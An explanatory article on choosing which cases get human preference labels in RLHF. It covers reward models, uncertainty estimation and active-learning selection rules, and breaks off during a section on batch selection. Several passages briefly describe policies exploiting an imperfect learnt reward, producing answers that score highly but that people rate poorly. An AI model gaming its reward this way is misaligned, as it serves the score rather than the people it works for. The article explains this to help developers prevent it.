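# Directing reinforcement learning feedback to uncertain cases and human-AI disagreements

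## How models learn from human judgements and why someone must choose the cases

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. A video game already has a score, but nobody can write a formula that tells good chatbot answers from bad ones across everything people ask. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead has people compare answers, then fits a scoring function to their comparisons. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and it is still a standard stage in training large language models.

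Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, and a model can write answers far faster than people can read them, so someone has to decide which answers people look at. One approach is to send people the cases where the model is uncertain. Another is to send them the cases where a person and the model disagree. Both of these intuitive approaches can go wrong, mostly because of how the training works.

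### One round of training

An assistant might answer both everyday questions, such as how to get candle wax out of a tablecloth, and medical ones, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. It starts out as a language model that its developers have already trained to answer questions. Before that training, the model would only have continued the text. Researchers call the trained model the policy, which means a rule that turns an input (here a question) into an output (here an answer).

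Suppose the policy writes two answers to the ibuprofen question. Answer A is a warning that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, when taken with some tablets, strain the kidneys, with advice to check with a pharmacist. Answer B is a cheerful assurance that the combination is fine for everyone. A person reads both and picks A. This judgement that one output is better than the other is called a preference label.

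The developers gather many thousands of preference labels and fit a reward model to them. This is a second network, often a copy of the language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, and its job is to give higher scores to the answers people chose. Then the policy goes back to work. It answers a fresh batch of questions, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

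average score − β × (drift from the starting model)

where β is a number the developers set. The drift term is there because the reward model only approximates what people would say, and a policy with no leash will find answers that score well without being good. The adjusted policy supplies the answers for the next round, and the cycle starts again.

Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that these labels record only that the chosen answer is better than the one beside it. Even if both answers to the ibuprofen question were wrong, the person would still pick one.

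The cycle in this form is about a decade old. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. At most a few hours of this feedback was enough for the policy to learn most of the tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the policy did; scoring everything by hand would have been impractical, since such systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The reward model reduces the number of labels needed by extending each human judgement, including any mistakes in it, to many cases that no human sees. Reading two medical answers carefully takes much longer than comparing two short clips.

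### From choices to scores

A person's choice is one answer or the other, while the reward model has to produce a number. The link between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

P(a beats b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. The sigmoid maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A difference of zero gives 0.5, meaning a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either answer. If answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 1.0, the difference is 1 and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A about 73 times in 100. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. Because only the difference affects the prediction, a score of 2.0 on its own doesn't show whether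 an answer is good.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make people's actual choices as probable as possible. For each label, the training loss is −log of the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If the person picks A, as predicted, the loss is 0.31; if the person picks B, it is 1.31. Each label pushes the two scores apart or together with a strength of one minus that probability, so the expected choice pushes with a strength of 0.27 and the surprising one with 0.73. If the gap between the scores is 4 instead of 1, the model is 98% sure of A, and a label confirming it pushes with a strength of only 0.02, so the developers learn almost nothing from it even though they paid the same for it.

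A surprising label may just be a mistake. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, reasoning that raters make errors at some constant rate however obvious the choice is. Under that assumption, the predicted probability can't exceed 95%, and a single surprising label changes the scores less.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant of the cycle, uses the same preference labels and formula but skips the separate reward model. It replaces r(a) with β times the logarithm of the ratio between answer a's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. Training then directly widens the gap in this quantity between chosen and rejected answers, so one stage of ordinary fitting replaces two.

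Reinforcement learning with "verifiable rewards" replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers. The program typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, for instance by comparing the final number in a sum with the correct result or by running tests on code. This works only where a program can do the checking, so the assistant could practise dosage arithmetic this way but not how to break bad news.

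### The labelling budget

Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while a label from a language model costs less than a cent. At those prices, a $500,000 contract, which is fairly small by industry standards, would buy between about 50,000 and 500,000 human labels.

Projects of this kind can label only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models answer each of some 60,000 questions. Thirty answers make 435 possible pairs per question, or about 26 million pairs in total, and they labelled one pair per question. Developers therefore always choose which cases to label, even when they choose by drawing at random.

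Active learning is training in which the learner chooses which cases get labelled. The developers first fit a model to a few labelled cases. They then run the model on the unlabelled cases, and a formula called the selection rule ranks those cases by how useful a label would be. The developers buy labels for the top-ranked cases, refit the model, and repeat until the money runs out. This may help because, in the words of *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), "not all pairs of responses are equally important". The pair behind the 0.02 push above is an example of an unimportant one.

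Melikidze and colleagues built a version for language models that runs in five steps. A pool of models writes candidate answers, a reward model predicts a score and a margin of uncertainty for each, a selection rule picks two answers per question, a judge labels the pair, and the reward model trains on the enlarged set before the next batch. With their best selection rules, they matched or beat datasets built without such selection while using as little as one-sixth of the labels. Other rules they tried did worse than random choice, so any selection rule should be tested against random selection with the same number of labels.

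The judge in those experiments was a large language model. It served as the oracle, the source of the labels that an experiment treats as correct. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise uses a reward model as its oracle, one far larger than the reward models under study. A model is a much more convenient oracle than a crowd of people, who get tired and bored and have differing opinions. A saving of five-sixths with such an oracle is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the cost of human labour would fall by as much.

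Labelling is also messier in practice than the five steps suggest. According to Lambert, vendors deliver human labels in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, buyers have to book labellers for subjects like mathematics weeks ahead, and much of the early data is discarded for poor quality. A selection rule that uses each answer to choose the next question has to work within that schedule.

### Which cases, which labeller, which repeats

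So far, "choosing the cases" has meant choosing what to label. Two other decisions are closely related, and all three are easy to confuse.

The assistant's developers have a limited budget for labels, so they have to choose which cases to label. If they use their next thousand labels on questions about tablecloths, they can't use them on questions about drug interactions.

Choosing who labels a case is a separate decision. The ibuprofen pair could go to a pharmacist, a crowd worker, or a machine judge, meaning a language model or reward model that gives labels in place of a person. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes a common way to account for differences between labellers in the Bradley-Terry formula, by multiplying the score difference by a number for the labeller's reliability. With the same score difference of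 1 as before, a pharmacist with a reliability of 2 picks the better answer 88% of the time, while a hurried crowd worker with a reliability of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time, which is not much better than guessing. Because the amount of information a label provides depends on who gives it, some methods choose the pair and the labeller together.

Developers can choose cases to train on again without buying anything new. If a program can check the answer to a question, the policy can attempt that question repeatedly. Lambert notes that training with verifiable rewards can involve hundreds or thousands of passes over the same few problems. But developers usually train reward models on each preference label only once, because the models start to memorise when labels are repeated.

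A case can be worth labelling even if the label it gets isn't worth repeated training. Suppose the reward model is unsure about the ibuprofen pair, which looks like a good reason to get it labelled, and a tired crowd worker mistakenly picks B. Training on that label ten more times would reinforce the error, while a second label from the pharmacist might correct it. The advice to "focus on the hard cases" fits both actions, though only getting the second label would help here.

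Some methods deliberately combine the decisions. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) adds active learning to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, obtaining labels for selected problems while the policy is training. Even then, it helps to ask which decision each uncertainty signal is meant to inform.

### Why the process is a loop

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, in which developers have only a fixed set of preference labels, from online RLHF, in which they can collect more labels during training and adjust how they collect them based on what they find.

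A fixed set of human judgements becomes a problem as soon as training changes the policy, because the reward model learnt from answers that earlier models wrote and the new policy writes different ones. Liu and colleagues point out that accurate predictions on the old answers do not guarantee accurate predictions on the new ones, and that the policy will tend to move towards answers that the reward model overrates. The resulting answers can be repetitive, long-winded or overdone in style, and can score highly with the reward model but poorly with people.

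The usual remedy is to collect fresh labels on the current policy's answers. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learnt reward. Lambert reports that language model developers work on the assumption that the best preference labels are those on answers from the model in training or a close relative, but concedes that the evidence for this is thinly documented. Meta collected preference labels for its Llama 2 models in 14 stages.

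Collecting fresh labels creates a feedback loop, however, because people can only compare answers that the current policy writes, and those comparisons train the next version. If the assistant learns in an early round to end every medical answer with advice to see a doctor, both answers in every pair will soon end that way. Comparisons then can't show that people would have preferred an answer without the advice, so the habit persists even though nobody ever judged it good.

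Active learning adds a second dependence. The policy already determines which answers exist, and now a model's estimates determine which of them a person sees. If the reward model's estimate for the ibuprofen pair is uncertain, the pair goes to a pharmacist. But if the reward model wrongly rates the cheerful answer B as better with high confidence, a rule that selects uncertain cases skips the pair. Training then makes answers like B more common, the reward model keeps scoring them highly, and the next search for uncertain cases skips them again. To catch the error, someone has to review a case that the rule did not select.

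## What it means for a model to be uncertain

Suppose the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B. The prediction alone doesn't show why the model is uncertain. The answers may be equally good, so that people would split evenly no matter how many the developers asked. Or the reward model may not have trained on anything like this pair, and its 50% reflects a lack of data. A human label is worth collecting in the second case but mostly wasted in the first.

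Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little data, so more labels would reduce it. They would not remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or ambiguity in the labels themselves. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data will produce a better forecast than 50% heads. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. The question of which hormone is missing in type 1 diabetes has only one correct answer, so any doubt about it must be epistemic. The question "which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several reasonable answers, so even a perfectly informed model should spread its probability over them.

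The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what information is available. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) points out that doubt caused by a vague question looks irreducible until the person who asked it clarifies it. Ambiguity that comes from differences among people is irreducible only while the model can't tell who is answering.

Tomov and colleagues define both quantities exactly for a case where the true probabilities p* are known and the model predicts p:

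total uncertainty = H(p*) + KL(p* ‖ p)

The entropy H, −Σ p log p, measures the aleatoric part. It is 0 for a certain outcome and 0.693 nats for an even choice between two (the nat is the unit when using natural logarithms). The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures the epistemic part, which is how far the prediction is from the truth, and is zero only when they match. If the reward model predicts a 0.5 probability that people choose A, and people split evenly, the aleatoric part is 0.693 and the epistemic part is 0. If 95% of people would choose A, the same prediction has an aleatoric part of 0.199 and an epistemic part of 0.495. The total is 0.693 nats in both cases.

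### Splitting the uncertainty with a committee

In practice nobody has p*, so developers need a substitute. They usually train several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. The models should make similar predictions where the labels determine the answer, but may differ elsewhere. Developers treat this spread, called committee disagreement, as a sign of epistemic uncertainty.

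*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, gives the standard decomposition:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

The average entropy of the members' predictions estimates the aleatoric part of the uncertainty. The mutual information estimates the epistemic part. It also measures how much we would learn, on average, about which member is right by labeling this case.

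If all three members of a committee predict 0.5, their average prediction is 0.5, which gives a total entropy of 0.693 nats. Each member's own entropy is also 0.693, so the epistemic part, which is the total minus the members' average entropy, is zero. If the members instead predict 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the average prediction and total entropy are the same, but the members' entropies are 0.199, 0.693 and 0.199, which average 0.363 and leave an epistemic part of 0.33 nats.

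*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) sets out a version for language models that uses variances. The total uncertainty is then 0.25 for both committees. All of it is aleatoric in the committee whose members agree. In the committee whose members split, 0.115 is aleatoric and 0.135, the variance of the three predictions, is epistemic.

These estimates can be badly wrong. If three members all predict 0.5, the epistemic estimate is zero even if 95% of people would choose A. The split committee's average could be exactly right if people are divided, though a label may still be useful there because two of the members are far off. Tomov and colleagues prove that high mutual information implies a large error in the average prediction when a question has a single right answer, but that this guarantee disappears when there are several.

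The paper's experiments are consistent with the proof. They used three different language models as a committee and measured how often mutual information correctly ranked two questions by the size of the true error. The rate was 85–87% on questions with one right answer, but 50–51%, about chance, on a set of questions with several right answers. The true distributions for that second set are estimates based on how often Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the question's subject, and the committee consisted of ready-made models rather than models trained on the same labels. Still, people's preferences between two decent answers are much more like the questions with several right answers than those with one.

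### Committees that share most of their weights

Five complete reward models take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient design from Google DeepMind, called an epistemic neural network. A single language model of nine billion weights, the backbone, reads the question and answer and turns them into a list of numbers. A hundred small networks, the heads, each turn that list into a score.

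Every head is the sum of two parts, one with fixed random weights and one that training adjusts. On familiar cases, the trained part learns to compensate for the random part, so the heads agree. It hasn't learned to do this on unfamiliar cases, so the random parts make the heads disagree. The design adds well under 5% to the number of weights. Before any training on preferences, it gave low variance to the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as answers to a question about the tone of a comment, and high variance to "positive" and "Neutral".

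The hundred heads share a backbone, so if it produces nearly the same numbers for two answers that differ in some important way, all the heads will miss the difference. Separate adapters or full copies avoid part of this problem, but they usually start from the same pretrained model. Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found in 2022 that disagreement within a committee of language reward models correlated only weakly with error.

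It also matters which quantity's spread the developers measure. Only the difference between two answers' scores affects the predicted preference, so two ensemble members can agree completely about a pair even if one scores both answers a hundred points higher than the other does. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, conclude that uncertainty about single scores is ill-defined when the only data are preferences. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the variance of the predicted choice probability. *RewardUQ* keeps the scores but adds a training penalty that centres them on zero.

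Xu and colleagues use a model that reads both answers at once and outputs the difference in reward between them. Its last layer also computes how far the pair lies from the training pairs, which gives an estimate of epistemic uncertainty in one pass, without a committee of models. On two standard tests of reward models, accuracy fell as this estimate rose.

### One model with many plausible settings

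Dropout can produce a committee of predictions from a single trained model. Dropout layers switch off randomly chosen units, normally only during training, to prevent memorisation. If developers leave these layers on and run the same case twenty times, different units are switched off each time, and the spread of the twenty predictions is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Training takes no more compute than for one model, but each prediction requires another run through the layers after the dropout. Researchers still dispute how well this spread reflects real gaps in the data.

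The Laplace approximation estimates uncertainty from the shape of the training loss around the trained weights, where the loss is lowest. The more steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value, the more precisely the labels determine that weight, because fewer nearby values fit almost as well. The approximation measures this curvature and treats the weights as following a bell curve, narrower where the loss curves more sharply. The spread in the weights then gives a spread in the scores.

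Measuring the curvature takes a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, with one entry for every pair of weights. For a billion weights that is 10^18 entries. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, therefore compute it for the last layer only, which in their reward model has about 512 weights, or some 262,000 entries. The uncertainty of an answer's score is then

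u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z)

where z is the list of numbers the backbone produces for the answer and H is the Hessian. The result is large when z points in directions that the labelled pairs rarely covered. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) puts the cost of this kind of estimate at a single pass through the model plus one multiplication by a matrix.

*RewardUQ* uses a simplified H that adds up, over all labelled pairs, the products of the differences between the two answers' numbers. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers doesn't change that sum, so with a fixed backbone the estimate depends only on which pairs people labelled, not on which answers they chose. A hundred contradictory labels on questions about painkillers would still give such questions a low uncertainty estimate. That is reasonable for a measure of epistemic uncertainty, as long as it isn't taken as a measure of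 whether the predictions are right.

Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, also keep a bell curve over the weights but update it after every label. Their method, Preference EKF, uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard robotics tool for tracking a hidden quantity through noisy measurements. Here the hidden quantity is the right setting of the reward model, and the measurements are people's choices.

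1. The developers train the network on a small warm-up set of labels and record how its weights move.
2. They find the 200 directions that account for most of the movement, and from then on change the weights only along those.
3. They start with a bell curve over positions in this 200-dimensional space.
4. When a label arrives, the filter compares it with the Bradley-Terry prediction, shifts the centre of the curve towards settings that fit the label better, and narrows the curve in the directions the label was informative about.
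5. To get a committee, they draw as many positions as they like from the curve and convert each back into a full set of weights.

Step 4 uses only the newest label, whereas the rival methods retrain on every label so far. On 12 simulated control tasks with 60 labels each, Preference EKF ran about 5 times as fast as a five-member ensemble and over 40 times as fast as a method that samples last-layer weights by long random walks. It also predicted held-out preferences at least as well as the rival methods. It used 100 sampled networks against the ensemble's five in that comparison, but it stayed ahead when every method used five.

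The reward models in the main experiments had only a few thousand weights, and the labels came from a formula. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of language models. A single bell curve suits a single annotator, and when they tried labels from a crowd, none of the methods predicted those labels well.

### What a language model's own answers reveal

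The policy and a machine judge are both language models, so their uncertainty can also be measured in three ways that take less computation. Token entropy is the entropy of the model's prediction for each next word or word fragment, averaged over the answer. It takes almost no computation beyond writing the answer, but requires access to the model's probabilities. It also rises when there are many ways to phrase the same thing. Agreement between samples avoids this problem by having the model answer the question several times and a program group the answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one. Ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one answer. Stated confidence is a number the model gives when asked how sure it is, which requires only a short extra prompt.

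*Why Don't You Know?* tested 16 uncertainty measures on five language models, using 539 questions in three versions each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. A measure scores 0 if it is no better than random at ranking good answers above bad ones, and 1 if it ranks them perfectly.

| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and vague questions mixed |
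|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.593 | 0.405 | 0.445 |
| Agreement between samples (best of five measures) | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

The two drops have opposite causes. If a question has three equally good answers and the model gives each a probability of one third, its entropy is log 3, or 1.10 nats, even though it isn't missing any knowledge. With vague questions, the models nearly always picked one interpretation and answered consistently, so the measured uncertainty was too low. The scores for stated confidence varied most between models. On questions with one right answer, the score was 0.855 for GPT-4.1 and 0.427 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

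Token entropy and sample agreement both describe the predictions of one model, so they mix the epistemic and aleatoric parts. Tomov and colleagues prove that no formula using only the prediction can separate the two. For any prediction over K possible answers, the true distribution might match it exactly, in which case the epistemic part is zero. The true distribution might instead put all its probability on the answer the model rated least likely. The model gave that answer a probability of at most 1/K, so the epistemic part is at least log K. A formula that uses only the prediction must give the same result in both cases. Stated confidence isn't computed by such a formula, but nothing ties it to either part.

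Comparing several models' answers provides information that sampling one model does not. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that even among the 5% of answers with the lowest single-model uncertainty, models disagreed more on wrong answers than on right ones.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things happen, so that 80% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.8 turn out as predicted. The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size.

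Calibration is a property of groups of cases, so a calibrated model's confidence may not show which answers are wrong. Suppose the assistant answers 1,000 questions, gets 800 right, and gives each answer a confidence of 80%. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't help a pharmacist find the 200 wrong answers. A pharmacist who checks 200 answers at random will find about 40 of them. Another assistant, equally accurate, reports 95% on 800 questions and 20% on the other 200, and is right at exactly those rates. It is also perfectly calibrated, but a pharmacist who checks the 200 low-confidence answers will find 160 errors. The other 40 errors are among the answers rated at 95%, because calibration requires 5% of those answers to be wrong.

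Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same point formally in *ProbabilityBench*. A model that reports the overall base rate for every case is calibrated, however much the cases differ. They built simulated worlds in which the true probability for each case is known, such as one of companies that may default on their debts, so that they could score every prediction by its KL divergence from the true probability. Real preference data usually has one label per pair, so predictions on it can't be scored this way.

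A rater who slightly prefers response A and a rater who is certain A is better both produce the same preference label. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* warns that training on such labels degrades calibration, and suggests recording the rater's confidence and training on the squared difference between that confidence and the model's prediction.

### How the methods compare

Most studies of reward models use one of these estimates without testing the others. *RewardUQ* compared four under the same conditions: 20 small heads on a frozen backbone; 8 sets of low-rank adapters (small trainable additions throughout the network); 20 dropout masks on a model trained by direct preference optimisation; and a single linear head with the Laplace approximation. It used training sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 preference pairs and tested the methods on a separate benchmark, RewardBench.

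Each method gives every answer a score with a margin on either side. A prediction counts as confident if the two answers' ranges don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident right predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

confident right / (right + 0.2 × wrong) − confident wrong / (wrong + 0.2 × right)

If a model gets 80 pairs right out of 100, 40 of them confidently, and is confidently wrong on 2, it scores 0.42. A model with the same accuracy but no margins, so that every prediction counts as confident, scores 0.40. The measure therefore adds fairly little to a model's score for being uncertain about the pairs it gets wrong, and a high score is weak evidence that a method is uncertain about the right cases.

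The Laplace head did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 small heads on the smallest training set. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The reward models started either from general-purpose Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, or from versions with up to 8 billion weights already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. The two methods that leave the backbone frozen did much better when starting from these specialised models. When starting from the general-purpose models, they did worse than adapters and dropout, whose training can change the backbone. Increasing model size brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

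Starting from a specialised model is good practical advice for anyone who can get one, but that model also relies on labels. Its 26 million pairs are about 400 times the smallest training set in the comparison. A project in a field those pairs don't cover, such as drug interactions, may benefit less.

The methods differed little in calibration. In a closer analysis of the general-purpose models with 0.6 and 4 billion weights, all four methods had an expected calibration error below 0.1. The one exception in the wider results was on the 32-billion-weight general-purpose model, where the margins from the set of small heads became much less reliable. *RewardUQ* tested all of these estimates on fixed data, without using them to choose which pairs to label.

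## Rules for choosing which cases to label

A drug might come in 1,000 doses of increasing size, where every dose up to some unknown cut-off is safe and every dose above it is harmful. A toxicologist who never makes mistakes will classify any dose for a fee. The cheapest way to find the cut-off is to ask about the middle dose, then repeat this with the upper half if that dose is safe or the lower half if it is harmful. Each answer halves the number of places where the cut-off could be, so ten questions are enough to search up to 1,024 places. Asking about doses at random takes about 667 questions on average, because the search ends only when the doses on both sides of the cut-off have labels.

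Developers rarely need the exact cut-off. If errors on a fraction ε of cases are acceptable, random choice needs about 1/ε labels, while repeatedly halving the range of possible cut-offs needs about log(1/ε), as Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy (2021) note in *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention*. Cutting the error from 1% to 0.1% takes ten times as many labels with random choice but only three or four more with halving. Reductions this large require a convenient problem and clean labels, and preference data rarely meets either condition.

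### What makes halving work

Halving is a special case of disagreement-based active learning, which David Cohn, Les Atlas and Richard Ladner introduced in 1994. The learner keeps every rule that fits the labels so far and buys a label only for a case on which those rules disagree. With noise-free labels, according to *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011), it needs about

θ × d × log(1/ε)

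labels. Here d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the available rules are, and it is 1 for a single cut-off. The disagreement coefficient θ measures how much disagreement remains among rules that are nearly right. Cut-offs that misclassify at most 1% of doses can disagree only within 1% on either side of the true one, which is 2% of the doses, so θ is 2.

Other problems are much harder. Suppose the drug is harmful only in a narrow band of ten consecutive doses among the 1,000. A "safe" answer now rules out very little, and halving can't begin until an answer comes back "harmful". Asking about every tenth dose takes about 50 questions on average to hit the band, compared with about 90 when doses are chosen at random. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) reports in its history of the field that most interesting families of rules seem to behave like the band in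 the worst case. A rare type of question that the reward model gets wrong poses a similar problem, since someone has to come across the first example before a more efficient search can begin.

### Noisy labels and models that can't be right

If the toxicologist is wrong one time in ten, halving usually fails, because a single wrong answer discards the half that contains the cut-off, and all ten answers are right only 35% of the time. Asking five independent toxicologists each time and following the majority raises the success rate to 92%. This takes 50 labels instead of 10, which is still a large saving. In general, the saving in labels remains exponential if the error rate stays below some limit under one half and the best available rule is also the true one.

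A selection rule loses its advantage when labels are close to coin flips. If 51% of people prefer one poem and 49% prefer another, finding out which is more popular takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, labels. The rule can't reduce that number, because there is only one pair to ask about.

Matti Kääriäinen showed in 2006 that the same 1/ε² limit can apply even when every label is correct, if none of the available rules is right. For example, a reward model might only be able to learn "longer is better" or "shorter is better", when the longer answer is better in 51% of pairs, with no pattern to which ones. The label for one pair then gives no information about the others, so choosing between the two rules is as hard as the coin-flip problem. Kääriäinen concluded that "exponential savings should not be expected in realistic models of active learning".

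Smaller savings are still possible. *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) describes an algorithm that, over a long stream of cases, requests labels for a share of roughly 2 × θ × the best rule's error rate. For a cut-off rule, where θ is 2, a 5% error rate means labeling 20% of the stream. *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* (2025) removes θ from the main term. Active learning then needs a fraction of the labels that random choice needs, and that fraction is proportional to the best rule's error rate. Leaving constants aside, it is a twentieth if the best rule is wrong on 5% of cases, but nearly a third if it is wrong on 30%, as it might be when people often disagree with one another.

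The model can also be allowed to abstain from answering. Suppose each abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, slightly less than the 0.5 expected from a random guess. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy prove that about log²(1/ε) labels are then enough to learn a cut-off, whatever the noise. With the two poems, the model can abstain without requesting any labels. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) gives an algorithm that abstains only where the two possible labels are almost equally likely. This avoids what the paper calls "noise-seeking" behaviour, in which active learning uses up its labels on cases that no number of labels would resolve.

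### The rules applied to four pairs

Most practical selection rules are shortcuts based on the uncertainty estimates described in the previous section. A made-up example shows how much their selections differ. A committee of four reward models predicts the probability that a person will prefer the first answer in each of four pairs.

| Pair | Members' predictions | Average (p) | Share of votes for first answer (v) | Score gap (g) | Uncertainty (u) |
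|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 0.51, 0.52, 0.52, 0.53 | 0.52 | 4/4 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Candle wax | 0.40, 0.45, 0.65, 0.70 | 0.55 | 2/4 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Ibuprofen | 0.05, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95 | 0.70 | 3/4 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
| Lithium | 0.88, 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 | 0.90 | 4/4 | 2.20 | 1.6 |

The score gap is the difference in scores that gives the average prediction under the Bradley-Terry formula. The last column is the last-layer uncertainty √(zᵀH⁻¹z) from the previous section, but z is now the difference between the two answers' lists of numbers. The lithium question, about the dose of a psychiatric drug, has a high u because no labelled pair resembles it. The four models agree about it anyway, which can happen when they all start from the same pretrained model.

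| Rule | Formula | Poems | Wax | Ibuprofen | Lithium | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least confidence | 1 − max(p, 1 − p) | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Poems |
| Vote entropy | −v log v − (1 − v) log(1 − v) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.562 | 0 | Wax |
| Vote variance | v(1 − v) | 0 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0 | Wax |
| Expected information gain | entropy of average − average entropy | 0.000 | 0.033 | 0.349 | 0.001 | Ibuprofen |
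| Fisher information (D-optimal) | p(1 − p)u² | 0.022 | 0.089 | 0.254 | 0.230 | Ibuprofen |
| Largest score gap | g | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 2.20 | Lithium |
| Largest uncertainty | u | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 | Lithium |
| Uncertainty minus gap | u − g | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.60 | Wax |
| Thompson sampling | 2v(1 − v), the chance of a comparison | 0 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0 | Random, most often wax |

**Least confidence**, also known as uncertainty sampling, picks the case whose prediction is closest to 0.5. Ranking cases by the entropy of p gives the same order when there are only two possible labels. The rule doesn't depend on why the prediction is close to 0.5, so it picks the poems, where the members agree that people are almost evenly split.

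A more elaborate rule can rank all four pairs in the same order as least confidence. *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF* (Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) considers the two ways a label could change the policy, depending on which answer wins. Its basic rule treats both outcomes as equally likely and divides the average size of the two updates by their standard deviation, a ratio that investors use to weigh return against risk. In direct preference optimisation, the sizes are proportional to 1 − p and p, so the ratio is 1/|1 − 2p|, which gives 25 for the poems and 1.25 for lithium.

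**Committee votes.** Query by committee picks the pair that splits the members' votes most evenly. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021) measures the split by the variance v(1 − v), following Christiano and colleagues. With two possible labels, vote entropy and vote variance always rank pairs in the same order. Neither measures how strongly a member favours an answer. If two of the predictions for the poems fell from just above 0.5 to just below it, the poems would tie with the wax pair for the highest score, even though the members' predictions would still be nearly equal.

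**Expected information gain** is the mutual information from the previous section. It takes the strength of the predictions into account, so it picks the ibuprofen pair, where confident members contradict one another. But the score depends heavily on the one dissenting member, and would drop from 0.349 to 0.004 without it. If the dissent comes from a fluke in training rather than a gap in the data, the label may teach the developers little.

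**Fisher information.** Statisticians have long used Fisher information to design experiments. It measures how precisely a set of observations determines a model's weights. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, apply it to the last layer of a reward model, where it is

I = sum over labelled pairs of p(1 − p) × zzᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p = 1/2, where the result is most uncertain. The factor zzᵀ represents the directions in which the two answers differ. A pair is therefore useful to label when its result is uncertain and its answers differ in ways that earlier labels haven't covered.

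Developers still have to turn this matrix into a single number. D-optimal design maximises its determinant, which shrinks the volume of the region of plausible weights. A-optimal design minimises the sum of the weights' variances, and G-optimal design minimises the largest prediction variance. Shen and colleagues choose D-optimality because it avoids inverting the matrix and doesn't require a list of cases to predict. If the matrix includes earlier labels, adding one pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)u², which gives the formula in the table. D-optimality is closely related to information gain when the plausible weights follow a bell curve, and here the ibuprofen pair scores highest under both rules.

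### Choosing a batch

Labelling vendors work in batches, and the highest-scoring cases in a pool are often near-copies of each other. If the pool contains a paraphrase of the ibuprofen pair, the paraphrase also scores 0.254, so taking the top two pairs means paying for almost the same label twice.

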